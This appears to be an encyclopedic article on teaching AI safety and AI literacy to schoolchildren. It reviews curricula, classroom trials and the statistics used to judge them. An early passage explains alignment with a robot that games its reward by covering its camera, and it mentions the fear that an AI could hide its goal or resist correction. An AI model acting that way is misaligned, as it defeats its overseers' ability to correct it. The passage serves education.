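# AI safety education for schoolchildren: curricula, comics, classroom programmes and the evidence on their effects

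## What schools mean by AI safety and how effects on pupils are measured

AI safety education for schoolchildren teaches them about the harm that artificial intelligence can do and ways of preventing it, through lessons, clubs, books or summer courses. Schools, charities, AI companies and volunteers provide it for pupils from primary age to about eighteen. Most of it is part of a larger subject, AI literacy, which means knowing enough about how AI works, its limits and its social effects to use and judge it sensibly. A smaller part comes from people who worry about where advanced AI is heading. They want teenagers to understand their concerns, and a few hope that some will choose careers in AI safety.

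### Two subjects under one name

In most classrooms, "AI safety" means using AI safely. Pupils learn to keep personal data out of chatbots, to check what chatbots produce, to recognise deepfakes (fabricated pictures, recordings or videos that pass for real) and not to mistake a companion app for a friend. The Raspberry Pi Foundation, a British computing charity, uses the phrase in roughly this way. Pupils face these risks directly and can do much to reduce them themselves.

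Many AI researchers use "AI safety" to refer to a different problem, alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what people intend, even when the systems are more capable than people. Engineers train modern systems by adjusting them until they score well on some measure, rather than writing out their behaviour line by line. The measure may leave out part of what the engineers wanted, a problem called goal misspecification. For example, if a cleaning robot is rewarded for every minute in which its camera registers no dirt, it can score as well by covering the camera as by cleaning the floor. Someone can uncover the robot's camera, but the fear about advanced AI is that a system with the wrong goal could be capable enough to hide that goal or stop people from correcting it, and that people would then lose control of the system permanently.

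Pupils cannot solve the alignment problem by being careful online. A lesson on alignment can at most help a child follow an argument, form a view about it, and perhaps want to work on the problem later, so success means something quite different than it does in a lesson on deepfakes. A pupil may also know one subject well and nothing about the other.

Researchers are split in a similar way. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, sorted 6,442 papers from twelve conferences into "safety" work, on control and catastrophic risk, and "ethics" work, on bias, fairness and other present harms. In their network of authors, 83% of collaborations were between researchers in the same group. Safety researchers tend to blame failures on a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers ask whose interests the objective served. Some on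 the ethics side add that attention to remote catastrophes draws money and talent away from people whom AI is already harming. Roytburg and Miller studied conferences, not schools, but the same complaint presumably applies when a school has three hours a term for AI and spends one of them on alignment, because school timetables are even tighter than research budgets.

### What the official frameworks cover

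The fullest official text is the OECD and European Union's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026), an AI literacy framework for primary and secondary schools. The OECD is a group of mostly rich countries that also runs the PISA tests. The two bodies presented the framework on 18 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners*, and no school system has to adopt it. It contains nineteen competences in four domains (engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and shaping it). Each competence has three levels, with a classroom activity for each level.

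Nearly all of the nineteen competences concern safe use, ethics or plain AI literacy, and none covers loss of control over advanced AI. Pupils check a chatbot's restaurant tips against other sources to see which are out of date or invented. They look through chatbot screenshots for features that keep people talking, such as "streak" counts and over-agreeable replies. They discuss why facial recognition works better on some groups of people than on others, and they compare the energy used to train a large model with what a household uses. The word "aligns" appears in its everyday sense in one competence, where pupils judge whether a particular use of AI "aligns with ethical principles and human values". The activities for that competence cover the imitation of artists, advertising based on browsing history, and climate forecasts.

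A teacher could still use some of the material to introduce alignment. The background chapters, which also appear in the German edition, the OECD and European Union's *Lernende für das KI-Zeitalter befähigen* (2026), cover training by trial, error and reward. They also explain that nobody can readily say what some algorithms are optimising, citing the work of Yoshua Bengio and colleagues on the International AI Safety Report. The glossary has entries for AI agents and for artificial general intelligence, which it notes does not exist at present, but none for alignment. One advanced activity illustrates goal misspecification, without using the term, through a navigation app that shortens some drivers' journeys while pushing congestion and noise into other people's streets. In another, pupils watch videos of self-driving cars and discuss when human judgement should override the algorithm.

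At the basic level of the framework, pupils learn to distrust phrases such as "AI thinks" and to describe AI as a non-human tool that works from patterns in data. This conflicts somewhat with popular explanations of alignment, which often describe machines as wanting things. The conflict is smaller than it looks, because a system can raise its score in a way nobody intended without wanting anything, and the OECD and European Union themselves describe AI systems as producing outputs likely to reach a goal or earn a reward, without awareness or intention. But a child who has learned that AI is "only a tool" could easily dismiss the whole alignment problem as science fiction, and a teacher of both subjects would have to address that.

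The omission does not look like an oversight by a small committee. More than 2,000 people from over 100 countries commented on the draft of May 2025, teachers being the largest group in the survey, at 41%. Many found the draft too rosy about AI and wanted more scepticism. The OECD and European Union report five recurring themes in the comments:

- pupils' reflection on their own habits, including attachment to companion apps and resistance to manipulation
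- pupils' power to make decisions about AI
- critical discernment
- environmental costs
- levels of progression that a school could realistically teach

The five do not include losing control of advanced AI. On the concern about AI companions, the framework cites a Common Sense Media survey in which 72% of American teenagers had used one.

UNESCO's 2024 competency framework for students, by Fengchun Miao, Kelly Shiohira and Natalie Lao, is one of the texts on which the OECD and the EU built. Its twelve blocks are arranged in four strands at three levels. One block, titled "safe and responsible use", covers AI safety in the everyday sense. None of the blocks is about alignment, though the one on human agency comes closest because it concerns people keeping control of decisions.

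PISA, the OECD's international test of fifteen-year-olds, will include media and AI literacy in 2029. More than 90 countries and economies will take part, according to ACER, the Australian research council that will run that round. Pupils are due to work in simulated online settings, including social media and generative AI tools, according to Media and Learning's *PISA 2029 to assess students’ Media and AI Literacy*. Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues (2026) set out the first draft of the test's framework in *Navigating an Evolving Digital World*. It has five competences: reflecting and acting ethically, access and use, analysis and evaluation, taking part and collaborating, and creating. It opens with the dangers of unreliable information, error-filled AI answers, cyberbullying, identity theft, invasion of privacy, defamation and grooming. In its sample task, a pupil gets instructions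 through a chat tool, opens a news page in a browser and searches in other tabs to judge it. Here too, safety means safe use, and the task is a decent attempt to test it by what pupils do. Vargas-Madriz and colleagues leave the more technical material about AI, and its uses outside media, to the separate AI literacy framework.

England plans to start teaching a revised national curriculum in September 2028. In its November 2025 response to the Curriculum and Assessment Review, the government promised more teaching on misinformation and disinformation and a broader computing GCSE (the exam pupils take at about sixteen). It also raised the possibility of a qualification in data science and AI for older pupils. These plans fall under safe use and general AI literacy, and the headline changes did not include alignment. The detailed curriculum is due in spring 2027, so this could still change.

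People who teach alignment to children have no official syllabus and no international test to show whether their teaching worked. They have to write their own test questions, which affects how much anyone should trust the results.

### Learning about AI and learning with AI

Most large reviews of "AI in education" examine whether pupils learn subjects such as algebra or English faster *with* help from a chatbot or automated tutor, and cover neither of the subjects above. The OECD's *Digital Education Outlook* (2026) deals with generative AI in this sense, and recommends using it selectively, in ways that do not replace pupils' own mental effort. The evidence is mixed. The OECD and European Union summarise the research as showing that pupils with AI tools may hand in better work, or seem to master an idea sooner, without any lasting gain. These findings do not show whether a lesson *about*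 AI teaches pupils anything about it, so a large average effect in a review of chatbot tutors is not evidence that a workshop on deepfakes works.

Gu and Ericson (2025), in *AI Literacy in K-12 and Higher Education*, reviewed 124 studies, nearly all from 2020 to mid-2024, after excluding work on AI as a teaching tool. They found the label "AI literacy" applied to activities as different as kindergarten children playing with social robots and undergraduates practising prompts for ChatGPT. They classify these activities by what the teacher takes AI to be (a technical mechanism, a tool or a social force) and by the purpose of the literacy (practical skill, critical judgement or some indirect benefit). A course in training image classifiers and a course in criticising them would fall into different categories, and a gain measured in one would be little evidence of what pupils learn in the other.

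Gu and Ericson judged this literature too varied in aims and methods for a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies into one average. Other researchers have still pooled results on AI literacy teaching, but their averages are hard to interpret without knowing which studies they combine.

### From enjoying a lesson to choosing a career

A programme may claim to have changed several things in its pupils, and the claims get harder to support as they get more interesting.

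Enjoyment is the easiest effect to measure. A form at the end of the session measures it well enough, and the result helps a teacher decide whether to book the workshop again. Confidence comes next, usually as a rating from one to five of how well pupils feel they understand AI. These ratings are self-reported, and they can fall even when pupils have learned a good deal. A girl who gave herself a four before the lesson may give herself a three afterwards because she has discovered how much she didn't know.

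Testing knowledge requires questions with right and wrong answers. If a test repeats the course's own examples, such as the robot with the covered camera, pupils can answer from memory. A better question would give them a new case, such as a hospital that rewards short waiting lists, and ask them to find the flaw.

Safe-use lessons aim to change behaviour, such as whether a pupil still checks a chatbot's answer three months later, at home, when homework is due. To measure this, researchers would need records of use or a realistic simulated task like those in PISA. Asking pupils what they intend to do costs much less, but it relies on self-report. Lessons on alignment involve hardly any everyday behaviour to observe, unless one counts reading further, joining a club or picking a course, so their teachers are tempted to go straight from measuring knowledge to tracking careers.

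There is a wide gap between saying you would consider a career and entering it. A fifteen-year-old can tick "I would consider working in AI safety" at the end of an enjoyable day without giving anything up. If that pupil ticked the box in 2026 and went straight from school to a three-year degree, they would graduate in about 2032. Finding out which careers pupils enter therefore means keeping in touch with them for most of a decade or obtaining education and employment records.

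Success at one step does not guarantee success at the next. Pupils can enjoy a lesson but learn nothing from it, or do well on the quiz and still paste their address into chatbots.

### What each kind of study can show

Suppose a school offers a term-long after-school course on AI safety. Sixty pupils apply for thirty places, and the school draws lots. On a 20-point test, the average score of the pupils who take the course rises from 11 to 14. The average for applicants who lost the draw rises from 11 to 12.5 without the course, because they are the sort of pupils who read about AI anyway. The average for classmates who did not apply rises from 8 to 9. A study could estimate the course's effect as 3 points if it measures only the gain among pupils who took it, 5 if it compares their final scores with those of classmates who did not apply, 2 if it compares the gains of those two groups, or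 1.5 if it compares the pupils who took the course with the applicants who lost the draw.

| Study design | Comparison | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|
| Test at the end only, course-takers against non-volunteers | 14 − 9 | 5 points |
| Pre/post survey of course-takers alone | 14 − 11 | 3 points |
| Quasi-experiment, comparing gains with non-volunteers | (14 − 11) − (9 − 8) | 2 points |
| Randomised trial among applicants | 14 − 12.5 | 1.5 points |

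The last figure is the one a school should want. The 12.5 estimates the counterfactual, which is what the same pupils would have scored without the course. This can't be observed directly, because the same pupils cannot both take the course and skip it, so the lottery losers are the best available stand-in. The remaining 3.5 points of the five-point gap are a selection effect, meaning that they come from who volunteered. Three of those points existed before the course began and can be measured with a pre-test. The other half-point arose because volunteers learn faster even without teaching, and the quasi-experiment also fails to remove it.

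Points on a home-made test mean little to outsiders, so researchers convert them into an effect size. The standardised mean difference divides the gap by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely pupils' scores spread. If the standard deviation is 4 points, the course's effect is 1.5 / 4 = 0.375, or a g of about 0.37 after the usual correction for small samples. Converting to an effect size doesn't correct a faulty comparison, so the naive one would have produced a misleading 1.25. Another common measure, r, is a correlation that runs from −1 to 1. With two equal groups, a g of 0.37 corresponds to an r of about 0.18. By a rule of thumb from the statistician Jacob Cohen, a g of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, while the thresholds for r are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5.

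The 1.5-point difference could still be due to chance. With thirty pupils in each group, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 3.6, so even this well-designed trial could not rule out that the course had no effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, the school would need about 112 pupils in each group. If whole classes were assigned by lot, it would need more, because classmates share a teacher and resemble one another. The required number is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the class size and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. For classes of 25 and a ρ of 0.15, the multiplier is 4.6, so each group would need about 515 pupils, or 21 classes, which is more than most small charities could manage.

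Weaker study designs are adequate for some purposes. A survey at the end is enough to measure enjoyment. Surveys before and after a one-hour lesson can be quite good evidence of knowledge gained, because pupils are unlikely to learn what goal misspecification means on their own in that hour, so the first score is a fair estimate of how they would have scored without the lesson. That estimate is no longer reliable over a school year, when AI is in the news every week. Before-and-after surveys are poor evidence of changes in confidence or career interest over any period, because pupils can tell which answers would please the visitor teaching the lesson. The results are distorted further if bored pupils are more likely to skip the second survey.

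The reliability of a quasi-experiment depends on how similar its groups are. Two parallel classes in one school, with similar scores beforehand, make a much better comparison than volunteers and non-volunteers. In a randomised trial, researchers don't have to guess whether the groups are similar, as long as they keep every pupil in the group assigned by the draw, including pupils who won a place and never turned up. The trial then measures the effect of being offered a place. If six of the thirty winners stayed away and the offer alone did nothing for them, the 1.5 points come entirely from the other twenty-four, for whom the effect was about 1.9 points.

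Selection bias is most severe when a programme chooses its pupils. A course that admits the keenest and ablest teenagers it can find will have alumni with impressive careers, even if the teaching has no effect. To measure what the course added, its organisers would have to choose at random among applicants good enough to admit, then follow those they turned away for as long as those they admitted.

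## Multi-week school courses, from MIT's DAILy curriculum to college-credit classes

Researchers and educators at MIT designed DAILy (Developing AI Literacy), a free course of about thirty hours for American middle schools, whose pupils are mostly between eleven and fourteen. It gives pupils more time to learn than a one-day workshop such as Day of AI Australia's. But when a school spreads the course over several months, a study of it needs a comparison group more than a study of a single lesson does.

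### How the course combines technology, ethics and careers

The course has 22 lessons of 45 to 50 minutes and takes about 32 hours in all, according to the *DAILy Curriculum* page of Everyday AI, the project that publishes the materials. The lessons alone would take about 18 hours, so the 32 hours presumably allows for work that overruns, such as the final project, which can last several days. Schools can teach the lessons in one block or spread them through another subject.

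The table sorts the lessons listed in Everyday AI's *The DAILy Curriculum* by their main subject. Eight are mostly technical, nine deal mostly with ethics or society, and five are about careers.

| Unit | How AI works | Ethics and society | Careers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction to AI | What AI is; decision trees | Algorithms as opinions; the ethical matrix; bias | Imagining a working day thirty years from now |
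| AI concepts | Learning from labelled examples; neural networks; classifying and generating | (Bias comes into the lesson on labelled examples) | Work personalities; reasons to choose science and technology jobs |
| Creative AI | What GANs are; how GANs work; writing a story with AI | Unanticipated consequences; who owns AI art; deepfakes; misinformation | How AI may change a job the pupil wants |
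| Society and AI | | The environmental cost of training AI; redesigning YouTube | A road map to a dream job |

A GAN, or generative adversarial network, is a pair of neural networks that train against each other. One produces pictures or other media, and the other tries to tell them apart from real examples.

Several lessons teach ethics through the technical work rather than in a separate block at the end. In the lesson on labelled examples, pupils use Teachable Machine, a Google tool, to train a program that sorts images. They look for things it gets wrong because the training pictures were too few or too alike, then choose better pictures and test it again. In Payne's (2019) *An Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Curriculum for Middle School Students*, an earlier MIT course with several of the same activities, pupils build a program to tell cats from dogs without knowing that their training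 pictures are lopsided. They discover the bias when the program does better on cats.

The career lessons are about working life in general. Pupils find out which of six "work personalities" they have, look up jobs that people of that type tend to enjoy, and consider how AI might change one of those jobs. They finish with a table of their preferred jobs and what each requires. One lesson promotes careers in science and technology, but the rest are just as relevant to a future nurse or lawyer, so a gain in "career awareness" from DAILy does not mean that a pupil has decided to work on AI.

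The course predates ChatGPT and explains generative AI through GANs, which newer methods have largely replaced for making images. The deepfake lesson teaches students to look for seven visual clues, including hair, teeth and asymmetry, which good generators no longer reliably leave. A teacher using the lesson today would do better to spend the time teaching students to check where a video came from.

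DAILy's 22 lessons cover bias, deepfakes and misinformation, but none is about alignment, even though the developers' list of the main ethical issues begins with preventing existential risks to humanity.

### Teaching ethics with a sandwich

The ethics strand begins in the second lesson with an activity about a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Everyday AI's lesson plan, *Algorithms as Opinions*, gives the teacher a fifty-minute timetable and a full script.

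The teacher first explains that an algorithm is a set of steps for turning an input into an output, as a recipe turns flour and eggs into a cake. The teacher and class then write the first few steps of a sandwich recipe together. This takes ten minutes, and pupils have another ten to write an algorithm for the *best* peanut butter and jelly sandwich. When they compare recipes, the teacher asks each pupil to complete the title "How to make the ____ PBJ" without using the word "best", and most choose a word like "tastiest".

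This leads to the lesson's main idea, that calling something "best" involves choosing what to optimise for. A pupil who wrote "put the jars away" was optimising for tidiness, and one who cut the bread into shapes was optimising for looks. The teacher then asks what Google's search algorithm optimises for, a question with a fairly definite right answer even though the lesson is about opinions. If someone answers "the best results", the teacher asks what word could replace "best" and keeps prompting until the class reaches clicks on advertisers' links.

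Pupils then spend ten minutes listing five goals that a sandwich recipe could have and five people who might care about the recipe. Parents and doctors come up easily. The teacher then asks who makes money from the food, which leads pupils to grocers, farmers, truck drivers and the companies that make the jelly. At the end of the lesson, each pupil chooses the most important goal, checks which of the five people share it, and does a short written exercise.

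The following lesson turns those lists into an "ethical matrix", a grid with the people down one side and the things they value along the other. Pupils mark who cares about what to see where interests agree or clash. The grid takes ten minutes in DAILy, according to Everyday AI's *Ethical Matrix Activity*. Payne's version is slower. Pupils fill in grids of increasing size, from one person and one value to five of each, and choose a goal for the recipe each time. The teacher then asks whether choosing became harder as more people were added, and whether a grid with only one person was fair. In the final project, pupils make a similar grid for YouTube's recommendation algorithm and design a version with a different goal.

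Pupils who follow all this have learned a useful lesson about AI, that somebody chose what a system optimises and that the choice suits some people better than others. The ethics researchers in Roytburg and Miller's study also tend to ask who chose the goal and whom it suits. Goal misspecification is a different problem, which would arise even if only one person's wishes counted, but a teacher could introduce it with the same worksheet. If the class scored recipes on speed alone, the winner might be a spoonful of peanut butter from the jar, which is quick but isn't a sandwich. The plan doesn't cover this, but it does teach pupils the word "optimise" and give them some practice in using it.

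### The first trial, in an online summer workshop

DAILy's developers published an exploratory study of the course in 2023. They had taught it to 25 pupils on Zoom during the pandemic, for ten hours a week over three weeks. The pupils came from a university's outreach programme for city children from low-income families, and many had a grade of C or lower in science or technology. Just over half were girls, and most were Black or Hispanic. They were not the high achievers who often fill summer courses on AI, but they had applied for the programme and may have been keener than their classmates.

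The developers also wrote the test, which had 39 questions on six technical topics. The average score rose from 24.4 before the workshop to 26.8 after it, or about half a standard deviation. The researchers counted only pupils who had attended at least 25 of the 30 hours, and there was no comparison group. Still, most of the gain probably came from the course, since few children would otherwise learn how a decision tree works during three weeks of summer holiday.

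Results differed by topic. Before the workshop, 7 of the 25 pupils realised that a phone app could send a timed reminder to turn off the lights without using AI, and 15 did afterwards. Scores on decision trees rose after about an hour of sorting pictures of pasta, but scores on neural networks did not rise. Pupils had enjoyed a forty-minute game in which they played the parts of a network, passing words along to build a caption for a picture, but afterwards more than half could not tell whether a network learns during training or during testing. The developers blamed the short time, the online format and the lack of real examples.

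Pupils did slightly worse after the workshop at recognising which technologies make predictions, though a drop that small could easily be chance. In class, one pupil argued that an ordinary car uses AI because the brake "predicts to stop when you press on it". When the researchers asked pupils to explain what AI is, the share of vague answers fell from 43% at the start to 17% at the end, and the share that combined several correct ideas rose from 4% to 22%. The share of wrong answers fell only from 35% to 30%.

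The six-topic test had little on ethics beyond a question about why a program might recognise men's shoes but not women's, which 16 pupils could answer. The main evidence on ethics comes from interviews with 19 pupils after the workshop. Sixteen suggested sensible ways to build a fairer system, usually by collecting more varied data. When asked about AI's harms, eight worried that people would become lazy or lose their independence, four described discrimination and four described deepfakes. Nobody interviewed the pupils before the workshop, so they may already have had at least the worry about laziness.

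Pupils' average rating of their own awareness of AI careers rose from 3.15 to 3.48 on a five-point scale. The largest rises were in knowing of jobs that use AI, knowing of a role model in the field, and talking about AI with friends and family. One boy had asked his mother whether she was afraid AI would take her job, and she said she was, but that she knew she would have another one. Another pupil expected to be able to reassure people worried about AI, or to fix things that went wrong. At the end, 15 of the 25 pupils said they would take a class on AI if their school offered one, up from 10.

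These changes in what pupils knew about jobs are modest, and believable because the course had just covered jobs. They are all self-reported, and pupils could agree to take an AI class without committing to anything, since the school does not yet offer one. Their overall attitude to AI, which was already favourable, hardly changed. Among the questions about AI's relevance, agreement fell most for the statement that they could use what they learned to help their community, perhaps because the course had shown them much more about how AI hurts people like them than about how it might help.

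### Two teachers and two school years

The developers had taught the workshop themselves, with five staff for 25 pupils, so it could not show whether the course would work in a normal school. *An Effectiveness Study of Teacher-Led AI Literacy Curriculum in K-12 Classrooms* (Zhang, Lee and Moore, 2024) tested this with two experienced technology teachers who had never taught AI. The comparison group was 69 of their pupils from the 2021–22 school year, who had no lessons about AI. In 2022–23 the same teachers taught all of DAILy to 89 new pupils. Both groups took the same test before and after, on the six technical topics covered by the workshop's test.

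The two groups started with similar scores. At the end, the taught pupils answered 64% of the questions correctly and the comparison pupils 56%. After allowing for each pupil's starting score, Zhang and colleagues found that a difference this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.0001).

The reported effect sizes are 0.88 for the taught group and 0.28 for the other. These figures appear to measure how far each group moved from its own starting point, so 0.88 is probably not the effect of the course. The difference between them is 0.60. Dividing the gap between the groups' final scores by the spread of those scores gives about 0.58, a medium effect by Cohen's rule of thumb. Allowing for chance alone, the range is roughly 0.26 to 0.90, and the real uncertainty is greater because all the taught pupils had one of the same two teachers.

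OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 weakened the study's design in a way nobody could have foreseen. It came a few months into the taught group's year, so only that group was learning about AI while everyone around them was talking about it. News about ChatGPT is unlikely to have taught eleven-year-olds how a GAN works, so the test results are fairly reliable. But it could well have changed how relevant they thought AI was to their own lives and future jobs, so the survey results on attitudes are much less reliable. The taught group was also older, with 43% of its pupils in eighth grade against 12% of the comparison group, though Zhang and colleagues found no significant link between grade and test results.

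The test also favoured the taught pupils, legitimately, because it covered the topics of the course. A higher score shows that they learned what they were taught. The researchers did not ask them what might go wrong with an unfamiliar AI system, or test them again months later. Zhang and colleagues list significant gains in general concepts, decision trees, labelled examples and GANs, but not in neural networks, which the summer pupils had struggled with. The comparison pupils finished with slightly higher scores on telling types of machine learning apart, though the difference was not significant.

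One teacher taught DAILy every day for two and a half months, and the other taught it once a week for five months. The daily pupils finished with 68% of answers correct and the weekly pupils with 61%, a significant difference after allowing for their starting scores. The weekly teacher said pupils kept forgetting the previous lesson and much of it had to be repeated. This is a plausible explanation, and a school choosing a timetable might reasonably act on it, but with only one teacher on each timetable, the study cannot separate the effect of daily lessons from that of a better teacher or an easier class.

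In the survey, the taught pupils gained more than the comparison group in how relevant they found AI, how much they knew about AI's effect on jobs, and how ready they felt to adapt to changes at work. Eighth-graders in the taught group rated their readiness highest, at 3.97 out of 5. Zhang and colleagues compared this with an average of 3.49 among sixth- and seventh-graders in the comparison group. This is not a fair comparison, since children may well feel more ready for work as they get older.

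Interest in AI, by contrast, fell from 3.45 to 3.31 among the taught pupils. The fall could be chance (p = 0.09), but the weekly teacher's explanation was that many pupils disliked learning that AI tools were biased, and some took offence. Both teachers wanted more examples of AI doing good. A course about the harms of AI can hardly avoid this problem entirely, and anyone who hopes such a course will attract teenagers to the field should probably measure their interest before and after it.

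Zhang and colleagues conclude that teachers without a background in AI can teach the subject successfully. That is fair, but the two teachers they studied had a lot of preparation. Each attended a 20-hour "book club" on AI, then spent 30 hours helping to teach the course at a summer camp, and joined monthly online meetings once the school year began. To reproduce what Zhang and colleagues tested, a school that adopted DAILy would need to give each teacher about 50 hours of training. It is unclear how much of the effect would remain if teachers downloaded the lessons and taught them without that training.

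New courses are appearing much faster than anyone tests them. On 19 August 2026, Day of AI (2026) launched a free curriculum for every grade from preschool through high school, with help from MIT researchers. It includes materials for teachers at any level of AI expertise. The DAILy results offer only weak support for courses of that kind, because they cover three grades and two far better prepared teachers.

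### A college course taken at high school

In *A Human-Centered Approach to Ethical AI Education in Underresourced Secondary Schools*, Kuskova, Howell and colleagues (2026) describe Responsible and Ethical AI, a course that earns pupils college credit. They ran it with the National Education Opportunity Network, a non-profit that offers college courses in poorer high schools. Nearly 180 pupils at twelve schools across the United States completed the course in its first year. All twelve schools receive, or qualify for, federal Title I money, which goes to schools with many low-income families.

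Each week pupils watch about an hour of recorded lectures, have lessons with a teacher at their own school, and join a video discussion led by an undergraduate, who also marks their work. They learn enough about machine learning, neural networks and large language models to argue about how people should use them. They spend most of their effort on cases from hiring, healthcare, public services and surveillance, saying under what conditions they would allow a system, who might be harmed and what safeguards they would want. They also hold policy debates and role-play as people who govern AI. At the end they revisit the definition of responsible AI they wrote at the start and explain how their thinking has changed.

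The ethics here is more demanding than in the sandwich exercise, and closer to what a future regulator or company lawyer would need. The cases are mostly about fairness, privacy and accountability. Pupils also discuss the tension between automation and human oversight, which is the closest they come to the concern about losing control of advanced AI. Kuskova and colleagues do not list alignment among the topics.

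The completion rate was 97.8%, with only about four pupils dropping out. This is impressive for a college-level course in schools with few advanced classes, and it shows that the schools managed to run the course and that pupils found it tolerable. But pupils had strong reasons to stay whether or not they were learning much, because the course was free, it carried credit, and a teacher in their own school supervised them. The completion rate also doesn't measure how much their reasoning about ethics improved, since it counts pupils who already reasoned well, pupils who improved enormously and pupils who did the minimum equally.

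The other evidence comes from surveys at the end of the course. On five-point scales, pupils' ratings averaged 4.65 on questions about whether the course had made them apply what they learned and consider different viewpoints, and 4.37 on questions about their confidence with college work. Kuskova and colleagues describe the second result as "strong gains", but they acknowledge that they didn't survey pupils before the course, and pupils who sign up for a college class might already have been that confident.

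About 68% of the pupils answered. If the rest would have given a neutral 3 on average, the 4.65 would fall to about 4.1, which is still favourable. A bigger problem than the missing answers is that pupils who say they were made to think about several viewpoints are describing the lessons, which doesn't show whether they judge a new case better than before. Pupils already write case analyses, so the organisers could test this with little extra work by setting similar cases in the first and last weeks and having someone mark both without knowing which was which. Kuskova and colleagues suggest surveys before and after the course and a closer look at pupils' written work, and they plan to do some of this in the round that starts in autumn 2026.

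The school teachers rated the course's meaningfulness to pupils at 4.88. The undergraduates, who led the discussions and, unlike the teachers, read and marked the essays, rated it at 3.92. Only eight teachers and twelve undergraduates replied, so the gap is weak evidence of a real difference.

Pupils gave their lowest rating, 3.61, to questions about whether the course had widened their plans for after school. Many said that they were looking at colleges they had not considered before, or that competitive ones now seemed within reach. Spending a term with undergraduates who took them seriously may have caused this, but teenagers of that age are thinking about college anyway, and some would have widened their search without the course. Considering more colleges also doesn't show that pupils will go on to careers in AI. Detecting an effect on careers would require a comparison like the randomised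 trial of STEM summer programmes that followed students through college.

### Large averages from small studies

Each of these courses reached only a few classes, so pooling many studies should help. Gu and Ericson thought the research too varied to combine, but others have combined it. *The Effects of K‐12 Artificial Intelligence Education in Enhancing AI Literacy* (2026), a meta-analysis in the *Journal of Computer Assisted Learning*, pooled 57 effect sizes from 16 articles on school classes about AI. The average effect on AI literacy was g = 0.892, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.548 to 1.236. An earlier review, *Meta-analysis on effects of artificial intelligence education in K-12 South Korean classrooms*, found almost the same figure, 0.897, from 64 studies carried out between 2019 and 2023.

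By Cohen's rule these are large effects, about one and a half times the gap of about 0.58 in the DAILy classrooms. But the next course a school buys may have an effect far from 0.9, because the confidence interval describes the *average* course, and single courses can fall far outside it. If the 16 articles carried about equal weight, the interval's width suggests that their results had a standard deviation of around 0.7, so many would lie between 0.2, a small effect, and 1.6, a very large one. Some of that spread is noise from small samples, and the rest would come from real differences between the courses, pupils and tests.

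The meta-analysis found no significant differences by type of publication, year or school level, and concludes that classes about AI have consistently positive effects across contexts. That conclusion is too strong, because sixteen articles are too few to reveal any but very large differences. If the articles had been split evenly between primary and secondary schools, for example, the two average effects would have needed to differ by about 0.7 for an ordinary test to detect the difference. Primary pupils could be learning twice as much as secondary pupils, or half as much, and such a comparison could miss it.

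The same limit applies to publication bias, the tendency for disappointing results to go unpublished. If journals preferred successes, unpublished work should show smaller effects than journal articles, so the lack of a significant difference by type of publication is only mildly reassuring. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, a study of 1,840 effect sizes from 67 meta-analyses, found severe publication bias in research on teaching *with* AI. Lessons *about* AI are a different subject, but there is reason to worry about bias there too, because the people who study them have just as much reason to publish the trials that went well.

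Pooling studies also cannot correct a poor comparison. If a reviewer entered the 0.88 figure from the DAILy classroom study as the effect of the course, it would be close to the average of 0.89 but would overstate the gap between taught and untaught pupils by half. Studies with no comparison group can provide only this kind of figure, so the more of them an average includes, the less it measures what the teaching added.

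The average is of little use for judging lessons on alignment, even if it is accurate. The 2026 meta-analysis compared articles by type, date and school level, but not by what the classes taught. If any of the 16 articles included lessons on alignment, the average would not show their effect separately.

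## One-day workshops in Australian secondary schools

Day of AI Australia, a free charity programme, offers lessons that teachers can spread over a term or fit into a single day, so it may suit schools that cannot find thirty hours for a course like DAILy. It launched in 2022 with materials from MIT and the education organisation i2 Learning, which the University of New South Wales (UNSW) helps adapt for Australian schools. The lessons reached 74,682 pupils in 2024, according to Day of AI Australia's *2024 Impact Report* (2025). By March 2026 the total since launch had passed 340,000, according to Day of AI's *Australian and New Zealand Students Receive Free, Curriculum-Aligned AI Literacy* (2026).

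Most of these pupils learn from their own teachers, who need no background in computing. In 2024 the programme also sent 22 university students, in pairs, to teach at 17 government schools in poorer areas. STA FM's *Inverell Indigenous Students to take part of AI Literacy Day* (2026) describes the plan for a larger workshop in regional New South Wales, where more than 100 Indigenous pupils would spend a day on lessons and games and then design their own AI product. The programme adds new material each year. In Day of AI Australia's *On the Fence*, a misinformation lesson and competition for October and November 2026, teams build AI agents that promote some health messages and suppress others on an invented social network.

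### Five lessons, but no pupil took them all

The main evidence on the workshops comes from *AI Literacy, Safety Awareness, and STEM Career Aspirations of Australian Secondary Students* (Bergh, Vassar and colleagues, 2026), a survey of pupils in Years 7 to 10, aged 12 to 17, at three government schools in New South Wales. Pupils filled in one paper survey before the first lesson and another after the last lesson on the same day, which gave 205 usable surveys from before the workshop and 163 from after it. Girls outnumbered boys 136 to 56 in the first set because two of the schools admit only girls, and another 13 pupils did not give their gender.

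The workshop draws on five lessons:

1. **What AI is and how it works.** Pupils experiment with AI models and discuss how they learn from data and make predictions.
2. **The ethics of AI.** Pupils look for bias and misinformation in examples from the media.
3. **AI safety and data privacy.** Pupils examine what online platforms do with personal data, what that data is worth, and the risks of deepfakes.
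4. **AI and misinformation.** Pupils practise telling AI-generated content from the real thing, and learn how misinformation differs from deliberate disinformation.
5. **AI in careers and industries.** Pupils work out who gains and who loses as AI changes an industry.

"Safety" here means safe use, and none of the five lessons is about alignment.

All the pupils took the first two lessons. Depending on their school's timetable, they then took either the two lessons on safety and misinformation or the one on careers. Bergh and colleagues pooled all the answers, so a rise in career interest or privacy skills may come partly from pupils who didn't take the relevant lessons.

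The researchers also had a ready-made comparison group because of the timetables. If the safety lessons work, pupils who took them should gain more on questions about privacy than pupils who took the careers lesson, and the reverse should hold for questions about jobs. With only three schools, this would have been a rough quasi-experiment, but it would have been more informative about the separate lessons than the pooled figures are.

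### Deepfakes before the workshop, and nothing after it

Bergh and colleagues surveyed 205 pupils before the workshop. Of these, 82.4% said they had seen a deepfake, 18.5% had shared one and 7.3% had made one. Fourteen said they had been the subject of one. About half (50.7%) said they knew how to report a deepfake, but only 34.1% felt they would know what to do if they were the subject.

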